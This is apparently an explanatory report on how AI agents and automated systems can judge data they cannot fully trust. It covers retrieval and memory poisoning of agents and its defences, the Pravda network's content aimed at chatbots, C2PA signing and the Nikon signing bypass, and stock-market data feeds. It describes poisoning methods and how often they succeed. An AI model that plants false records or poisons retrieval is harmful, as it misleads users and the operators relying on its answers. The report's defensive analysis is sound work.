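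TechRadar also reports the results of MINJA, a 2025 study in which the attacker could only send the agent ordinary queries. On GPT-4o mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 3.1 8B, more than 95% of attempts got a false record into the agent's memory, and more than 70% of attacks succeeded. Attackers can harm other people this way only if the agent keeps different users' records in a shared memory. A January 2026 paper on medical-record agents argues that MINJA's conditions were idealised, and nobody has shown how well such attacks work in realistic deployments.

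Memory makes both conditions easier for the attacker to meet. The agent itself saves the attacker's claim as a note, and agents tend to treat their memories as their own experience. By the time the agent uses the note, it may have no way to tell that the claim came from a stranger's page.

Forcepoint proposes storing each memory with its origin, the type of source, whether the user confirmed it, and a risk score. The agent holds any new memory that contradicts an old one until the user confirms it, and treats bank details and security contacts with extra suspicion whatever their origin. The check for contradictions would catch a changed account number, but a first entry has nothing to contradict, so Forcepoint also raises the risk score when an unfamiliar company appears.

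### Filters that read the text

The oldest defences look for something odd in the document. One measure is perplexity, which is higher when a language model assigns the text a lower probability. Crude attacks that string together words just to get the document retrieved have high perplexity, but articles written by a language model generally don't. In the FORGE test, a perplexity filter reduced the score only from 38.5% to 29.3%.

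A better measure of oddness would help only for a while, because the attacker writes all the text that the filter checks, and can test drafts on a similar filter and publish one that passes. The attacker can adjust tone, citations and apparent expertise in the same way. Text filters work only if false documents read differently from true ones, so they fail against an attacker who writes carefully.

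*RAGSentinel* (Quan, Gao and colleagues, 2026) compared several other approaches. The table shows the results for Mistral 7B on HotpotQA, a benchmark of questions that draw on more than one document. The attack used PoisonedRAG to plant one of the ten retrieved documents.

| Defence | What it relies on | Attacker's answer | Correct under attack | Correct with no attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 60% | 38% | 73% |
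| InstructRAG | The model explaining which documents are useful | 52% | 43% | 71% |
| CrAM | Checking documents against one another | 57% | 34% | 70% |
| RobustRAG | Reading each document separately, then combining the answers | 30% | 57% | 57% |
| AstuteRAG | The model's own knowledge | 17% | 67% | 68% |
| TrustRAG | Grouping documents, and the model's own knowledge | 17% | 68% | 68% |
| RAGSentinel | Agreement among most of the documents | 9% | 63% | 68% |

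Quan and colleagues emphasise that their own method, RAGSentinel, let through the fewest planted answers. But AstuteRAG and TrustRAG, which both draw on what the model learned in training, gave slightly more correct answers. Using that knowledge works for questions about films and cities, but it can't work for a supplier's bank account, which no model should have learned. People use retrieval mostly for things the model doesn't know.

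### Taking a vote among documents

RAGSentinel looks for the document that disagrees with the rest. It gives a separate language model the question alone, then the question with each retrieved document in turn, and records how far each document shifts that model's internal state. After subtracting the average shift, which mostly reflects the shared topic, it finds the geometric median of what remains, the point x that minimises

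‖x − z₁‖ + ‖x − z₂‖ + … + ‖x − zₖ‖

where z₁ to zₖ are the adjusted shifts of the k documents. Documents far from this point are dropped, and at most half (rounded up) go to the model that answers. The median matters because one extreme value barely moves it. If five documents give a tower's height as 50, 51, 52, 53 and 500 metres, the mean is 141 but the median is 52.

The attacker can't see these internal states directly, so they are harder to manipulate than wording. When Quan and colleagues designed attacks with full knowledge of the method but no access to the separate model, the attacks' success rate on HotpotQA rose only to about 11%.

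The method has a price when nobody is attacking. With Llama 3.1 8B on the MS-MARCO benchmark, it lowered correct answers from 86% to 72%. Under attack, it raised them from 60% to 71%. If attackers target a fraction f of the questions, the two arrangements do equally well when

86 − 26f = 72 − f

which gives f = 0.56. Attackers would have to target more than half of all questions before the defence produced more correct answers. That is one of its least favourable results (with Mistral 7B on the same benchmark it cost nothing), and an answer chosen by an attacker usually does more harm than an ordinary mistake. Still, an operator should measure the price before paying it.

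RAGSentinel's mathematical guarantee holds only if fewer than half of the retrieved documents are planted and true and false documents produce clearly different shifts. Attacks succeeded less than 14% of the time when two of ten documents were planted, but with four or more, the model gave the attacker's answer more often than the correct one. An attacker can easily produce that many with a language model. In the FORGE experiments, 52% of the retrieved documents were planted when the attacker could plant five, so a vote would have favoured the attacker.

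Fetching more documents helps if the attacker has published only a few. In the FORGE test, it cut the score from 38.5% to 23.9%. But the extra documents must be independent. Suppose a supplier really has changed banks, and a search returns nine old invoices and one new letter. None of the ten documents is planted, but the nine invoices repeat the same outdated fact, so a consensus filter would discard the letter. The models also tend to give weight to repeated text, which favors the invoices too.

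### Judging documents by where they came from

An attacker who can write anything still can't easily publish it on a medicines regulator's website or enter it in a company's supplier record. Origin is therefore harder to fake than content, provided that the system records it reliably. (Cryptographic signatures are one way to do that.)

An operator can use a source's origin to exclude it or to weight it. Xu and colleagues mention a method called RA-RAG that weights sources by credibility. Weighting can be much more accurate than a plain vote. Suppose three independent sources, each right 60% of the time, answer yes to a question, and a fourth, right 95% of the time, answers no. If both answers were equally likely beforehand, the first three together favour yes by 1.5 × 1.5 × 1.5, or about 3.4 to 1, while the fourth favours no by 19 to 1. In such cases, a vote would be wrong more often than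 not.

This approach assumes that somebody has rated the sources correctly and that the good ones are not compromised. Like an allowlist, it can let through whatever an attacker manages to post on a trusted site. An agent restricted to a few good sources will also find nothing on topics they don't cover, and its operator has to decide whether it should then stop or look elsewhere.

Researchers have paid too little attention to protecting the document collection itself. In the survey by Xu and colleagues, 42 of 64 attack studies examine planting material before retrieval, but only four of 56 defence studies focus mainly on protecting the collection, by controlling what enters it or tracing a bad answer back to the document responsible. An operator who owns the database can start with the more basic step of limiting who may write to it, but nobody can do this for the web as a whole.

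### The Pravda network

The best-known dispute about planted material on the web concerns the Pravda network, about 150 pro-Kremlin websites that republish claims from Russian state media and similar sources. The network published about 3.6 million articles in 2024, yet one of its English-language sites averaged only 955 visitors a month. NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, argued in *A well-funded Moscow-based global ‘news’ network has infected Western artificial intelligence tools* (2025) that the articles were intended for AI systems. It tested ten chatbots on 15 false claims that the network had spread.

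A few weeks later, Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues ran their own test and got a very different figure (*LLMs grooming or data voids?*, 2025).

| | NewsGuard | Alyukov and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbots | 10 | 4 |
| Prompts | 15 claims, each phrased in three ways | 13 prompts, each entered eight times per chatbot |
| Answers | 450 | 416 |
| Answers that repeated a false claim | 34% | 5% |
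| Answers that linked to the network | 12% | 8% |

Much of the gap probably comes from the prompts. NewsGuard used three kinds: neutral questions, questions that assumed the claim was true, and deliberate attempts to produce misinformation. If the neutral questions had drawn false answers only 5% of the time, the other two kinds would have needed to average 48% to produce NewsGuard's overall rate, which is quite possible. Alyukov and colleagues criticise the company for using prompts designed to evade safety filters and for not publishing the full set. In its *Frequently Asked Questions About Our Methodology*, NewsGuard replies that such prompts are "a feature, not a bug", because real users arrive with assumptions and some want propaganda. That is a fair reason to test these prompts, but it doesn't justify combining their results with those from neutral questions in a single headline figure.

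The academics also say that NewsGuard mixed up repeating a claim with flagging it as false. This seems only partly right. NewsGuard counted debunkings separately (48% of answers), but it did classify an answer as misinformation if it repeated a false claim with a warning.

The two tests had closer results for how often chatbots linked to the network's pages, at 12% and 8% of answers, than for how often they presented its claims as true. In the academic test, only four of the 34 answers that linked to the network used it to support a false claim. In NewsGuard's audit, at least 95 of the roughly 151 false answers contained no link to the network, partly because two of the chatbots never cite sources. Those answers may have come from other sources, since the network copies its claims from elsewhere.

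### Where reliable sources have nothing to report

Alyukov and colleagues attribute most of the effect to data voids, topics on which reliable sources have published little. In their test, links to the network appeared almost entirely in answers to narrow questions that closely matched its stories, such as detailed claims about biological laboratories in Ukraine and Armenia. They argue that if Russia had successfully "groomed" the models, the links should have appeared across all kinds of questions.

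This is good evidence that the network had not changed what models learn in training. It is weaker evidence against deliberate retrieval poisoning, because a planted page is most likely to be retrieved where few other pages compete with it. An attacker who understood this would choose narrow topics. Lawfare similarly argues that disinformation can exploit data voids once fringe outlets have repeated a story widely enough. Alyukov and colleagues acknowledge that someone may create a void on purpose.

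When an event is invented, there are at first no accurate reports about it. NewsGuard, for example, asked ten chatbots why Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, had banned Donald Trump's social network, Truth Social. He had not, and the app had never been available in Ukraine. Until the rumour spread, no newspaper had a reason to report that there was no ban, so the first articles on the subject all said that there was. Six of the ten chatbots repeated the story. Checking whether most sources agree does not help here, because there are no accurate documents to form a majority, and 150 websites that copy from the same places amount to very few independent sources.

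Blocking the network has also proved difficult. NewsGuard notes that the network keeps adding new domains. According to The Decoder, Microsoft's Copilot stopped quoting the Pravda sites in March 2025 but then began citing the network's posts on VK, a Russian social platform. A list of banned sources must be updated as the attacker adds new ones. A list of permitted sources avoids this problem, but an agent limited to it can answer fewer questions.

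Later tests also suggest that AI tools' answers depend heavily on the sources available to them. Lin and Blachez (2026), in *Chinese State-Sponsored Content Dominates the Mandarin Media Ecosystem*, tested 11 AI tools on ten false pro-China claims. The tools repeated the claims 33% of the time in Mandarin and 24% in English. The NewsGuard researchers attribute this difference to the sources and systems behind each language. In August, NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) reported on 30 questions based on recent Russian, Chinese and Iranian falsehoods. The chatbots did surprisingly well, but the AI summaries above search results warranted more caution, depending on the product.

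AdNews' *Poison groups are ‘lobotomising’ AI systems* (2026) reports that, for a time that year, people who asked the search engine DuckDuckGo whether Donald Trump was dead got one such summary wrongly saying that he was. Members of a Reddit group devoted to feeding AI systems false information had posted that he died of rabies on 7 June. One of the posts said that the vice president had infected him with a bite, on the advice of the health secretary, who had cited an article he wrote in red crayon at the age of 14. Reddit took no action against the group because it considered the posts obvious satire.

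Reliable outlets cover the president constantly but rarely report that he is still alive, so a search for news of his death could turn up little except the joke. A search engine could require a report from an established news organisation before accepting that a president has died, and treat the absence of one as strong evidence that he is alive. Banning Reddit would be a crude remedy, since its users are often a good source on questions such as how a washing machine holds up after five years.

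## Signed records of origin, and Nikon's revoked certificates

Some defences against planted documents give more weight to good sources, which works only if the agent knows where each document came from. A name at the top of a page is poor evidence, because anyone can type it. Signing standards attach a record of origin to a file and protect that record with a cryptographic signature. The best known is Content Credentials, which covers images, video, audio and documents. The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry group that includes Adobe, Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon, publishes it.

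### How a photograph gets its credentials

Suppose a driver delivers 40 boxes of paper and photographs them on the loading dock with a Pixel 10. The supplier sends the picture to the payment agent as proof of delivery. Lynch and Hanna (2025) announced in *How Pixel and Android are bringing a new level of trust* that Google's camera app adds Content Credentials to every photograph it takes on a Pixel 10.

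The phone first writes assertions, which are statements about the file. In an example from C2PA's specification, they include camera details, a location and a thumbnail. Another assertion contains a hash of the image, a short string computed from the file's contents. If someone later paints ten more boxes into the picture, the hash no longer matches, and nobody knows a practical way to alter a picture while keeping its hash.

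The phone then lists the assertions in a claim, with a hash of each one, and signs the claim:

signature = Sign(private key, claim)

Only the holder of the private key can make this signature, but anyone can check it with the matching public key. The claim contains a hash of every assertion, and one assertion contains a hash of the image, so a single signature protects them all. C2PA calls the whole package a manifest, and the phone stores it inside the image file.

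A public key is a long number, so the agent also needs to know whose it is. The manifest includes a certificate, in which a company called a certificate authority vouches that the key belongs to a particular signer. A validator, the program that checks credentials, traces the certificate back to an authority on its trusted list.

Under C2PA, a manifest is "valid" if it follows the format, the signature matches, the certificate was in date and the validator has not found the certificate revoked. It is "trusted" if the certificate also leads back to an authority on the list. Since anyone can set up an authority and issue certificates to themselves, the payment agent should normally accept only trusted manifests.

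### Getting onto the list

C2PA maintains the list, and any authority that meets its certificate policy can join (C2PA, 2025). Companies that make cameras and software apply separately to a conformance programme. The Content Authenticity Initiative's *C2PA conformance program* explains that applicants sign a legal agreement, submit documents about their product's security and answer questions from staff. (Adobe and others founded the initiative, which promotes the standard and documents its open-source tools.) Once C2PA accepts a product, a listed authority can issue certificates for it. Each certificate records one of two assurance levels, so an operator could have an agent require the higher one for large payments.

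Until the end of 2025, a company could buy a certificate from any authority and ask to join an interim list. C2PA froze that list on 1 January 2026, but certificates already on it still count under the older rules. The Content Authenticity Initiative's *Trust lists* notes that the public Verify website was still using the interim list after the freeze.

It is unclear how closely C2PA examines products. DigiCert (2026), which sells certificates, describes a technical and security evaluation and compares the process to product certification. But Trust Over IP's *The C2PA Conformance Program* (2025) reported that applicants in the first phase vouched for their own compliance. *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media* (Golaszewski, Krawetz and colleagues, 2026) likewise found that certification relied largely on self-reporting and did not examine how products worked or review their source code.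 A well-documented product can still sign content it shouldn't, and only testing the product is likely to reveal this.

### Nikon's camera signs a picture it did not take

On 27 August 2025, Nikon released firmware for its Z6 III camera, the first Nikon product to support the company's Authenticity Service. Nikon aimed the service mainly at media organisations and creators who need people to trust their work. Within about a week, the photographer Adam Horshack found a way to bypass it.

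The Z6 III has a multiple-exposure mode that can combine a new shot with an existing raw file (unprocessed sensor data) on the memory card. Horshack supplied a file from a second Z6 III that had no signing function, and the first camera signed the result as its own. Nikon Rumors' *Major vulnerability in Nikon’s C2PA feature on the Z6 III* (2025) published the method on 3 September. Nikon confirmed the problem the next day and soon suspended the service.

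Horshack then used an AI model to make a picture of a pug flying an airliner. He encoded it in Nikon's raw format, placed the data inside a genuine raw file from the second camera, and got the first camera to sign it. An online validator accepted the credentials. As heise online's *Nikon struggles with security problems in photo authentication* points out, he bypassed the cryptography without breaking it. The Nikon camera's own software had signed the picture with the camera's real key.

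Nikon told registered users by email that it would invalidate every certificate issued between the launch and the suspension. Nikon Rumors' *Nikon sent out a new notice* reproduces the email, which said the credentials on their existing images were "no longer valid and cannot be used as proof of provenance". A news photographer who had used the service properly therefore lost the proof of origin for genuine pictures. Nikon could hardly have spared them, because a validator can't distinguish a genuine picture's signature from the pug picture's.

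PetaPixel's *Nikon Can’t Fully Solve the Z6 III’s C2PA Problems Alone* (2025) reported that cameras that already had a certificate could keep signing pictures after the suspension, until their owners connected them to Nikon's cloud service, which removed the certificate. Anyone who wanted to keep signing false pictures could do so by not connecting their camera to the service.

Revoking a certificate also does not change the copy inside each picture. The authority records the revocation in a separate signed list, according to APNIC (2026), the internet address registry for the Asia-Pacific region. A validator therefore has to check separately for revocation, and PetaPixel found that the available tools did not do so by default.

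| What the validator does | The pug | A genuine photograph from the same camera |
|---|---|---|
| Checks before the revocation | Accepts | Accepts |
| Checks after it, with default settings | Accepts | Accepts |
| Checks after it, and looks for revocations | Rejects | Rejects |

The results for the pug come from Horshack's tests, and those for the genuine photograph are inferred from the shared certificate. The validator never classifies both pictures correctly. Rejecting both is safer, but an agent should then treat a rejected picture as unsigned, not forged. heise online's *Lessons learnt from the C2PA debacle* says that few fakes were likely to be in circulation, so most of the pictures that lost their credentials were probably genuine.

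The problem lasted well beyond September. Golaszewski and colleagues found that more than six months after the revocation, which they date to November, Adobe's Inspect tool still reported the camera's signature on an AI image as valid. Another validator, Verifieddit, marked it invalid, and neither tool mentioned the revocation. An agent's conclusion would have depended on which tool its operator had installed.

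### Why a validator may not check for revocation

C2PA makes the online check optional because asking an authority about one certificate can reveal which file someone is looking at. It also rules out downloading the authority's full list of revoked certificates, which it considers too large and slow. Golaszewski and colleagues reply that a full list would protect privacy better. That seems right, since the authority would learn only that somebody had downloaded the list. They add that version 2.4 of the specification, from April 2026, addressed none of their concerns.

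The signer can also obtain the authority's answer when signing and attach it to the file. Together with a time-stamp from a separate trusted service, this shows that the certificate was good at that moment, so the signature can remain valid after a later revocation. The rule makes sense for stolen keys, because photographs that the owner signed in May are still genuine if a thief takes the key in June.

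The rule does not suit a design flaw like Nikon's, which was present from the first day. A time-stamp proving that the camera signed the pug picture before the revocation would protect that picture too. Horshack's pictures failed when he forced the check, so they evidently lacked this protection. A similar flaw in a camera that adds time-stamps might be much harder to undo.

An operator can reduce the risk by having the agent read the validator's detailed codes as well as its overall grade. C2PA has one code for a certificate that was not revoked at signing, and another for an online revocation check that the validator skipped. A manifest can be graded "trusted" in either case. For a high-stakes decision, the agent should require the code showing that the certificate was not revoked.

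The codes also distinguish an altered image from a revoked or expired certificate. Golaszewski and colleagues describe an image from a pilot project by Arizona's Secretary of State that passed validation in January 2025 and failed a year later, although the file had not changed. An agent that treated every failure as a sign of forgery would have wrongly suspected that office.

### What the driver's signature proves

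A valid signature on the driver's photograph shows which key signed it and that nobody has changed the signed parts since. *Authenticated Contradictions from Desynchronized Provenance and Watermarking* (2026) emphasises that it does not establish that the assertions are true.

The boxes may be empty, or the driver may have photographed another picture on a screen. Someone may have removed the boxes an hour later, and ten wet boxes may have been just outside the frame. The record of origin can also be incomplete, because C2PA encourages software makers to let people choose whether to include certain information.

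Even the guarantee that nothing has changed has exceptions, because the hash can leave out parts of a file. On the Pixel 10 Pro, it leaves out the location. Golaszewski and colleagues changed the location in a photograph from that phone, and a validator displayed the false location without detecting the change. A supplier could therefore fake proof of delivery by photographing boxes in its own warehouse and changing the location to the customer's.

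The researchers could also replace a photograph's time-stamp, because nothing in the signed data refers to it. An honest time-stamping service certifies only the current time, so it is easiest to make an old photograph look recent. A supplier could then use last month's photograph to claim payment for this month's paper.

The credentials are still useful to the payment agent, because a supplier who generates a picture of boxes with an AI model can't easily get a trusted camera signature for it unless the camera has a flaw like Nikon's. But the warehouse's delivery log is the better source on whether the paper arrived, because somebody there counted the boxes.

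### Provenance for data

An AI agent mostly reads material other than photographs. PROV, which the World Wide Web Consortium published in 2013, is a general standard for describing where data came from. Its three basic elements are entities, such as files and database entries; activities, which use or produce entities; and agents, which are the people, organisations or programs responsible for entities and activities.

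A change to the supplier record could look like this in PROV:

| Item | Relation | Related item |
|---|---|---|
| New account entry | wasGeneratedBy | Update on 3 March |
| Update on 3 March | used | Letter from the supplier |
| Update on 3 March | wasAssociatedWith | Clerk in the finance department |
| Entry in the purchasing database | wasDerivedFrom | New account entry |

This record would help with two of the payment agent's earlier problems. If complete, it would show that the clerk never consulted the payment log, so the log still counts as fresh evidence. It would also show that the purchasing database only copied the supplier record.

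However, PROV does not require a signature. Someone who can change the account number may also be able to invent a letter and a clerk to explain the change, unless the company signs the history or stores it where that person can't edit it.

The Data & Trust Alliance, a group of large companies, released its Data Provenance Standards in 2024 to describe whole datasets. The fields are grouped under source, provenance and use. To check the age of a dataset, an agent could read its issue date, the date of the previous version and the range of dates when somebody generated the data. The last of these usually matters most, because a dataset issued yesterday may contain addresses collected in 2019. The agent could apply the test

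today's date − end of the date range ≤ maximum age

with a maximum that the operator sets for each kind of fact. None of these three dates shows when a particular entry stops applying, which was the information that made models switch correctly in the experiments of Ahmed and colleagues.

To check permitted use, the agent could read the fields for the licence, the intended use, the location of any consent documents, and limits on where a company may store or process the data. An agent that finds a list of suppliers' contacts licensed only for handling invoices should not use it to send them advertising. Checking a list of allowed countries is easy to automate, but a description of intended use requires interpretation, and an agent trying to finish its task may interpret it generously. The issuer fills in the fields, so they are only as reliable as the issuer.

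### Many signers, few known checks by agents

In February 2026, C2PA reported that more than 6,000 of its members and affiliates had live applications of Content Credentials. TikTok joined the coalition's steering committee in July. These are signs of wide industry support, but they don't show what share of online pictures carry credentials. A picture can also lose its credentials if a program strips the file's metadata, which may remove the manifest too.

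For now, the absence of credentials is weak evidence that a photograph is fake. If, to use invented numbers, 5% of genuine photographs and 1% of fakes carry trusted credentials, finding them multiplies the odds that a picture is genuine by 5 (0.05 / 0.01), while finding none multiplies the odds by 0.96 (0.95 / 0.99). If 90% of genuine photographs and still 1% of fakes carried credentials, finding none would multiply the odds by about 0.1, and honest photographers without a signing camera would start to look suspicious.

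There is no good public evidence that widely used AI agents routinely check Content Credentials before acting on a file. C2PA designed the system mainly for people, who are supposed to draw their own conclusions from the signer and other signals. An operator could give an agent an open-source validator as a tool. The agent would have to run the validator itself, because anyone can put the words "credentials verified" next to a picture on a web page.

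### Whose signatures count

Anyone may use the standard, but C2PA decides whose signatures validators trust by default. imgkey, an anonymous website, reports that this has caused tension with free-software developers and independent publishers who want to issue their own certificates. A large news organisation can afford the engineers and lawyers needed to get its own signing product approved, but a local paper with two employees may not be able to. If it can't, validators will list it as an unknown signer, and an agent that discards everything below "trusted" will not show users the paper's reporting.

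According to imgkey, C2PA replies that the list only controls default labels, and that an unlisted signer's signature still passes the mathematical check. The specification also encourages validators to let users add other lists. Costs need not be high either. SSL.com, which sells certificates, offers one free certificate for a year and 10,000 time-stamps to applicants who have completed the conformance programme, according to its guide *How to Submit to the C2PA Conformance Program*.

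The objection is partly right, but the list favours technology companies more than publishers. C2PA approves products, so a local reporter with a Pixel 10 gets the same camera credentials as one from an international news agency. A small paper is at a disadvantage when it wants to sign under its own name. Separate lists of publishers could help. *Trust List Information*, a draft proposal from c2pa-explorations, suggests letting a manifest link to such a list, for example the one kept by the news standards body IPTC. But anyone can publish a list, so the operator would still have to decide which ones to trust.

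The reply about labels also holds up better for people than for agents. A person who sees a signer marked as unknown may still recognise the local paper's name, but an agent will probably apply whatever threshold its operator left in place.

A private list may work better for a company that deals with the same firms year after year. C2PA allows validators to keep a list of signers the user has chosen to trust, whether or not they are on C2PA's own list. The finance department could call the paper supplier on a known number, confirm its certificate and add it to the private list. The agent could then check the signature on every invoice. The department, rather than C2PA, would decide to trust the supplier, and it would have to remove the certificate if the supplier's key were stolen.

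## Stock-market data feeds that were late, missing or false

A payment agent can hold an invoice with a questionable signature for a day while somebody phones the supplier, but a program that trades US shares may have a few thousandths of a second to decide whether the prices it receives are right. Exchanges and regulators have therefore had to settle in advance which prices count and what to do when those prices are late, missing or false.

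### How a trading program learns the price

A US share has no single official price. Gayed (2026), in *The SEC Wants to Drop the Rule Behind 17 Stock Exchanges*, counts 17 exchanges that trade US stocks. Each has its own best bid, the highest price a buyer there will pay, and its own best offer, the lowest price a seller there will accept. Every exchange sends both to a securities information processor, a central system that merges them into one consolidated feed. The feed carries the national best bid and offer:

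national best bid = the highest bid on any exchange

national best offer = the lowest offer on any exchange

Suppose three exchanges quote the same share.

| Exchange | Best bid | Best offer |
|---|---|---|
| A | $49.98 | $50.01 |
| B | $49.99 | $50.02 |
| C | $49.97 | $50.00 |
| National best | $49.99 (from B) | $50.00 (from C) |

A program that reads the feed will send a sale to B and a purchase to C. As the brokerage Themis Trading explains, Nasdaq runs the processor for Nasdaq-listed shares, and every exchange that trades those shares must supply its data to that processor. The regulator and the exchanges therefore share the role of designating the source, since the regulator requires a common feed and the exchanges jointly choose who runs it.

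Some firms also buy direct feeds from the exchanges and merge the data themselves, which is faster because it leaves out a step. Gayed cites an official estimate that a broker connected to every exchange pays about $5.7 million a year for data and connections. A direct feed avoids the processor's faults but not the exchange's, since the direct feed and the processor's feed both start in the exchange's computers.

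A single bad quote can set the national price because the formulas use a maximum or a minimum, unlike RAGSentinel's document filter, which uses a median. Suppose the share drops to $49.50 and exchange B's data arrives late. B's old bid of $49.99 is now the highest in the country, so programs will send their sell orders there. In a falling market, the exchange with the most outdated data tends to look like the best place to sell.

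This is tolerable because a quote is also an offer to trade. A program can test B's bid by sending B an order, and anyone who posts a false price risks having to trade at it. There is no such check on a forged account number in a supplier record.

### Protected quotes and self-help

Rule 611 of Regulation NMS, which the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) adopted in 2005, gives some quotes legal protection. If one exchange offers a share at $50.00, another venue generally may not sell it to a customer at $50.01. The rule protects an exchange's best quote only if the exchange displays it and fills orders against it automatically. Venues must keep written procedures reasonably designed to prevent trades at worse prices.

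An exchange whose computers have seized up may go on displaying an attractive price that nobody can trade at. Rule 611 therefore has an exception, known as self-help, for a failure, material delay or malfunction at the exchange showing the better price. The SEC set out the conditions when it adopted the rule:

- the exchange has repeatedly failed to respond to orders within one second, after allowing for the time the orders take to travel;
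- the firm has considered whether its own systems are at fault, and if they are, it must fix them instead;
- the firm notifies the exchange at once;
- the firm's written procedures specify in advance, in objective terms, when it will use the exception.

This is a better fallback rule than most in the earlier cases. The trigger is a measurement, so nobody has to judge whether the exchange is trustworthy. The second condition guards against blaming an exchange for the firm's own fault, which is an easy mistake because a firm with a broken cable will see every exchange stop responding. The firm bypasses only the failing exchange and continues to respect the others.

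A separate exception for ordinary delay permits a trade if the exchange's own best quote within the previous second was no better than the price of the trade. The law thus treats a quote as stale after about a second, whereas a supplier's account number may stay valid for years.

The self-help exception has two gaps. An exchange that responds quickly with absurd prices still passes the one-second test. The exception also lets a firm disregard an exchange, but provides no substitute for the consolidated feed when that feed stops.

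### A rule that may not last

Rule 611 was still in force at the start of December 2026, but it was probably going to be rescinded soon. On 11 June the SEC proposed rescinding it along with Rule 610(e), which restricts quotes that match or overlap those on other exchanges (*Proposed Rescission of Rules 611 and 610(e)*, 2026). The vote was unanimous, according to Gillison's *Wall Street regulator proposes to scrap ‘order protection rule’* (2026). The comment period ended in August, and the SEC received about 1,200 letters. In October the SEC's trading director, Jamie Selway, called the end of Rule 611 "a Q1 event in all likelihood", meaning the first quarter of 2027.

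The case for repeal is mostly about cost. Firms must take every protected quote into account, so they have to connect to exchanges where they would otherwise do little business. Gayed notes that ten of the 17 exchanges each handle under 1% of trading by value. The SEC expects a broker to save about $307,000 a year for each exchange it drops. Citadel Securities, a large trading firm, argues that repeal could hurt ordinary investors, according to Finance Magnates' *The SEC Wants to Scrap a 20-Year Stock Rule* (2026). The SEC also described a compromise that would protect quotes only on exchanges above a certain share of trading. Based on recent figures, a 1% cutoff would protect seven exchanges and a 2% cutoff six.

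Repealing the trade-through rule would give each broker more of the designator's job. Brokers would still have to seek the best execution for customers, and the consolidated feed would continue. SIFMA's *The Trade-Through Rule and Crossed Markets Provisions of Regulation NMS* (2026), a letter from a trade association, quotes Selway describing the national best bid and offer as "a consistent baseline for best execution". But a broker could decide that a tiny exchange's slightly better price was not worth pursuing. Firms would no longer need the self-help exception, and its one-second test would end too unless they kept it voluntarily.

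### 6 May 2010: late quotes and vanishing buyers

On 6 May 2010, US share prices fell by 5–6% within minutes and recovered almost as fast. The SEC and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates futures, published a joint report that autumn. Most of this timeline comes from an edited summary of the report in MarketWatch's *SEC, CFTC blame algorithm for flash crash* (2010). The E-Mini is a futures contract that tracks the S&P 500, an index of large US companies.

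| Time (p.m.) | Event |
|---|---|
| 2:32 | A mutual fund company starts selling 75,000 E-Mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion |
| 2:41–2:44 | The E-Mini falls about 3% |
| 2:45:13–2:45:27 | It falls another 1.7%, and standing orders to buy drop below 1% of their level that morning |
| 2:45:28 | The futures exchange pauses the E-Mini for five seconds, after which it begins to recover |
| About 2:45 | Many automated firms that trade individual shares pause, and buyers disappear |
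| About 3:00 | Most share prices are back near their earlier levels |

The fund company used a program set to sell contracts at a target of 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price. The volume figure was accurate, but the program used it to gauge how many buyers wanted the contracts, which volume does not measure. In the 14 seconds from 2:45:13, high-frequency traders, whose programs buy and sell many times a second, passed contracts among themselves. They traded over 27,000, about 49% of a total of roughly 55,000, but bought only about 200 more than they sold. A seller aiming for 9% of that total would have offered about 5,000. As volume rose, the program sold faster. This sale took 20 minutes, whereas the company had previously taken more than five hours to sell the first 75,000 contracts of another large sale, using manual trading and programs based on price and time.

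Individual shares hit their worst prices after the futures had begun to recover. Firms that normally stand ready to buy and sell had programmed their systems to stop trading when prices moved too far. Their staff then had to work out whether the prices were real. Some quotes from the New York Stock Exchange were reaching the consolidated feed late, so a firm that compared that feed with a direct one could see two different prices for the same share. Staff also worried about losses, about computers overloaded by nearly ten times the usual volume, and about a catastrophe they hadn't yet heard of.

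Some firms returned with worse prices or smaller orders, and many left. Exchanges required certain firms to quote at all times, and those firms met the obligation with stub quotes, which were placeholders so far from the market price that nobody expected to trade on them. When every serious buyer had gone, a bid of one cent was the best available. More than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities took place at prices at least 60% away from those of minutes earlier, some at a cent or less and others at up to $100,000.

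Many of the sellers were ordinary investors with stop-loss orders, which automatically sell a share once its price falls to a set level. A stop-loss order is a very simple agent that treats the latest price as authoritative on whether to sell. It usually can't distinguish a price that fell because the company is doing badly from one that fell because there were few buyers.

The damage was limited to a small share of trading, since over 98% of the shares traded between 2:40 and 3:00 sold within 10% of their 2:40 price. That evening the exchanges and the industry's self-regulatory body cancelled trades more than 60% away from the reference price, but an investor who had sold at 55% below it had to bear the loss.

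### What started the fall?

Chilton, a CFTC commissioner at the time, concluded in *Crash Cart* (2010) that there was "no one culprit". The joint report gave the fund company's sale a large role in the crash, without naming the company. The figures in the summary only partly support this view of the sale. By 2:45 the program had sold about 35,000 contracts, while all sellers of its type together had sold over 80,000 more than they bought. The program sold the other 40,000 or so after the low point, as prices rose. The sale probably put serious strain on a nervous market, but it is too simple to say that it alone caused the crash.

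*The Flash Crash*, a study of the E-Mini's detailed trading records, found that high-frequency traders did not cause the crash. It cites a survey in which over 80% of US retail advisers named overreliance on computers and high-frequency trading as the primary contributors. The joint report's figures suggest that high-frequency traders still made the crash worse, since they sold about 2,000 contracts in the minutes when the price first plunged.

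The importance of late data is also disputed. Nanex, a market-data company, argued that delayed New York quotes had attracted sell orders to prices that no longer existed. A rule that sends orders to the highest bid goes wrong this way in a falling market, because outdated bids are higher than current ones. Staff at the two agencies did not consider the delays the primary factor, but they accepted that uncertainty about data had influenced firms' actions. Both can be right, since a delay too small to start a crash can still lead a firm to stop buying. Nasdaq had also invoked self-help against NYSE Arca, another exchange, at 2:37, but regulators did not consider that a main cause either.

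In 2015 US authorities added another suspect, the London trader Navinder Sarao, and accused him of spoofing, which means placing orders one intends to cancel so that others misjudge supply and demand. He pleaded guilty the next year. Spoofing makes the order book misleading without hacking it, and the spoofer avoids the usual penalty for a false quote by cancelling before anyone can accept. Sarao had reportedly switched off his program at about 2:40, just before the steepest fall, so his share of the blame is hard to measure.

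### Why a pause that protects one firm can empty the market

Each firm's decision to pause was reasonable. Suppose a firm earns one cent a share by buying from sellers and reselling to buyers, but would lose 50 cents a share if the price it acted on were false. By the threshold used for the payment agent, it should keep trading only if the price has more than a 50/51 chance, or about 98%, of being correct. During the crash, few firms could have been that confident.

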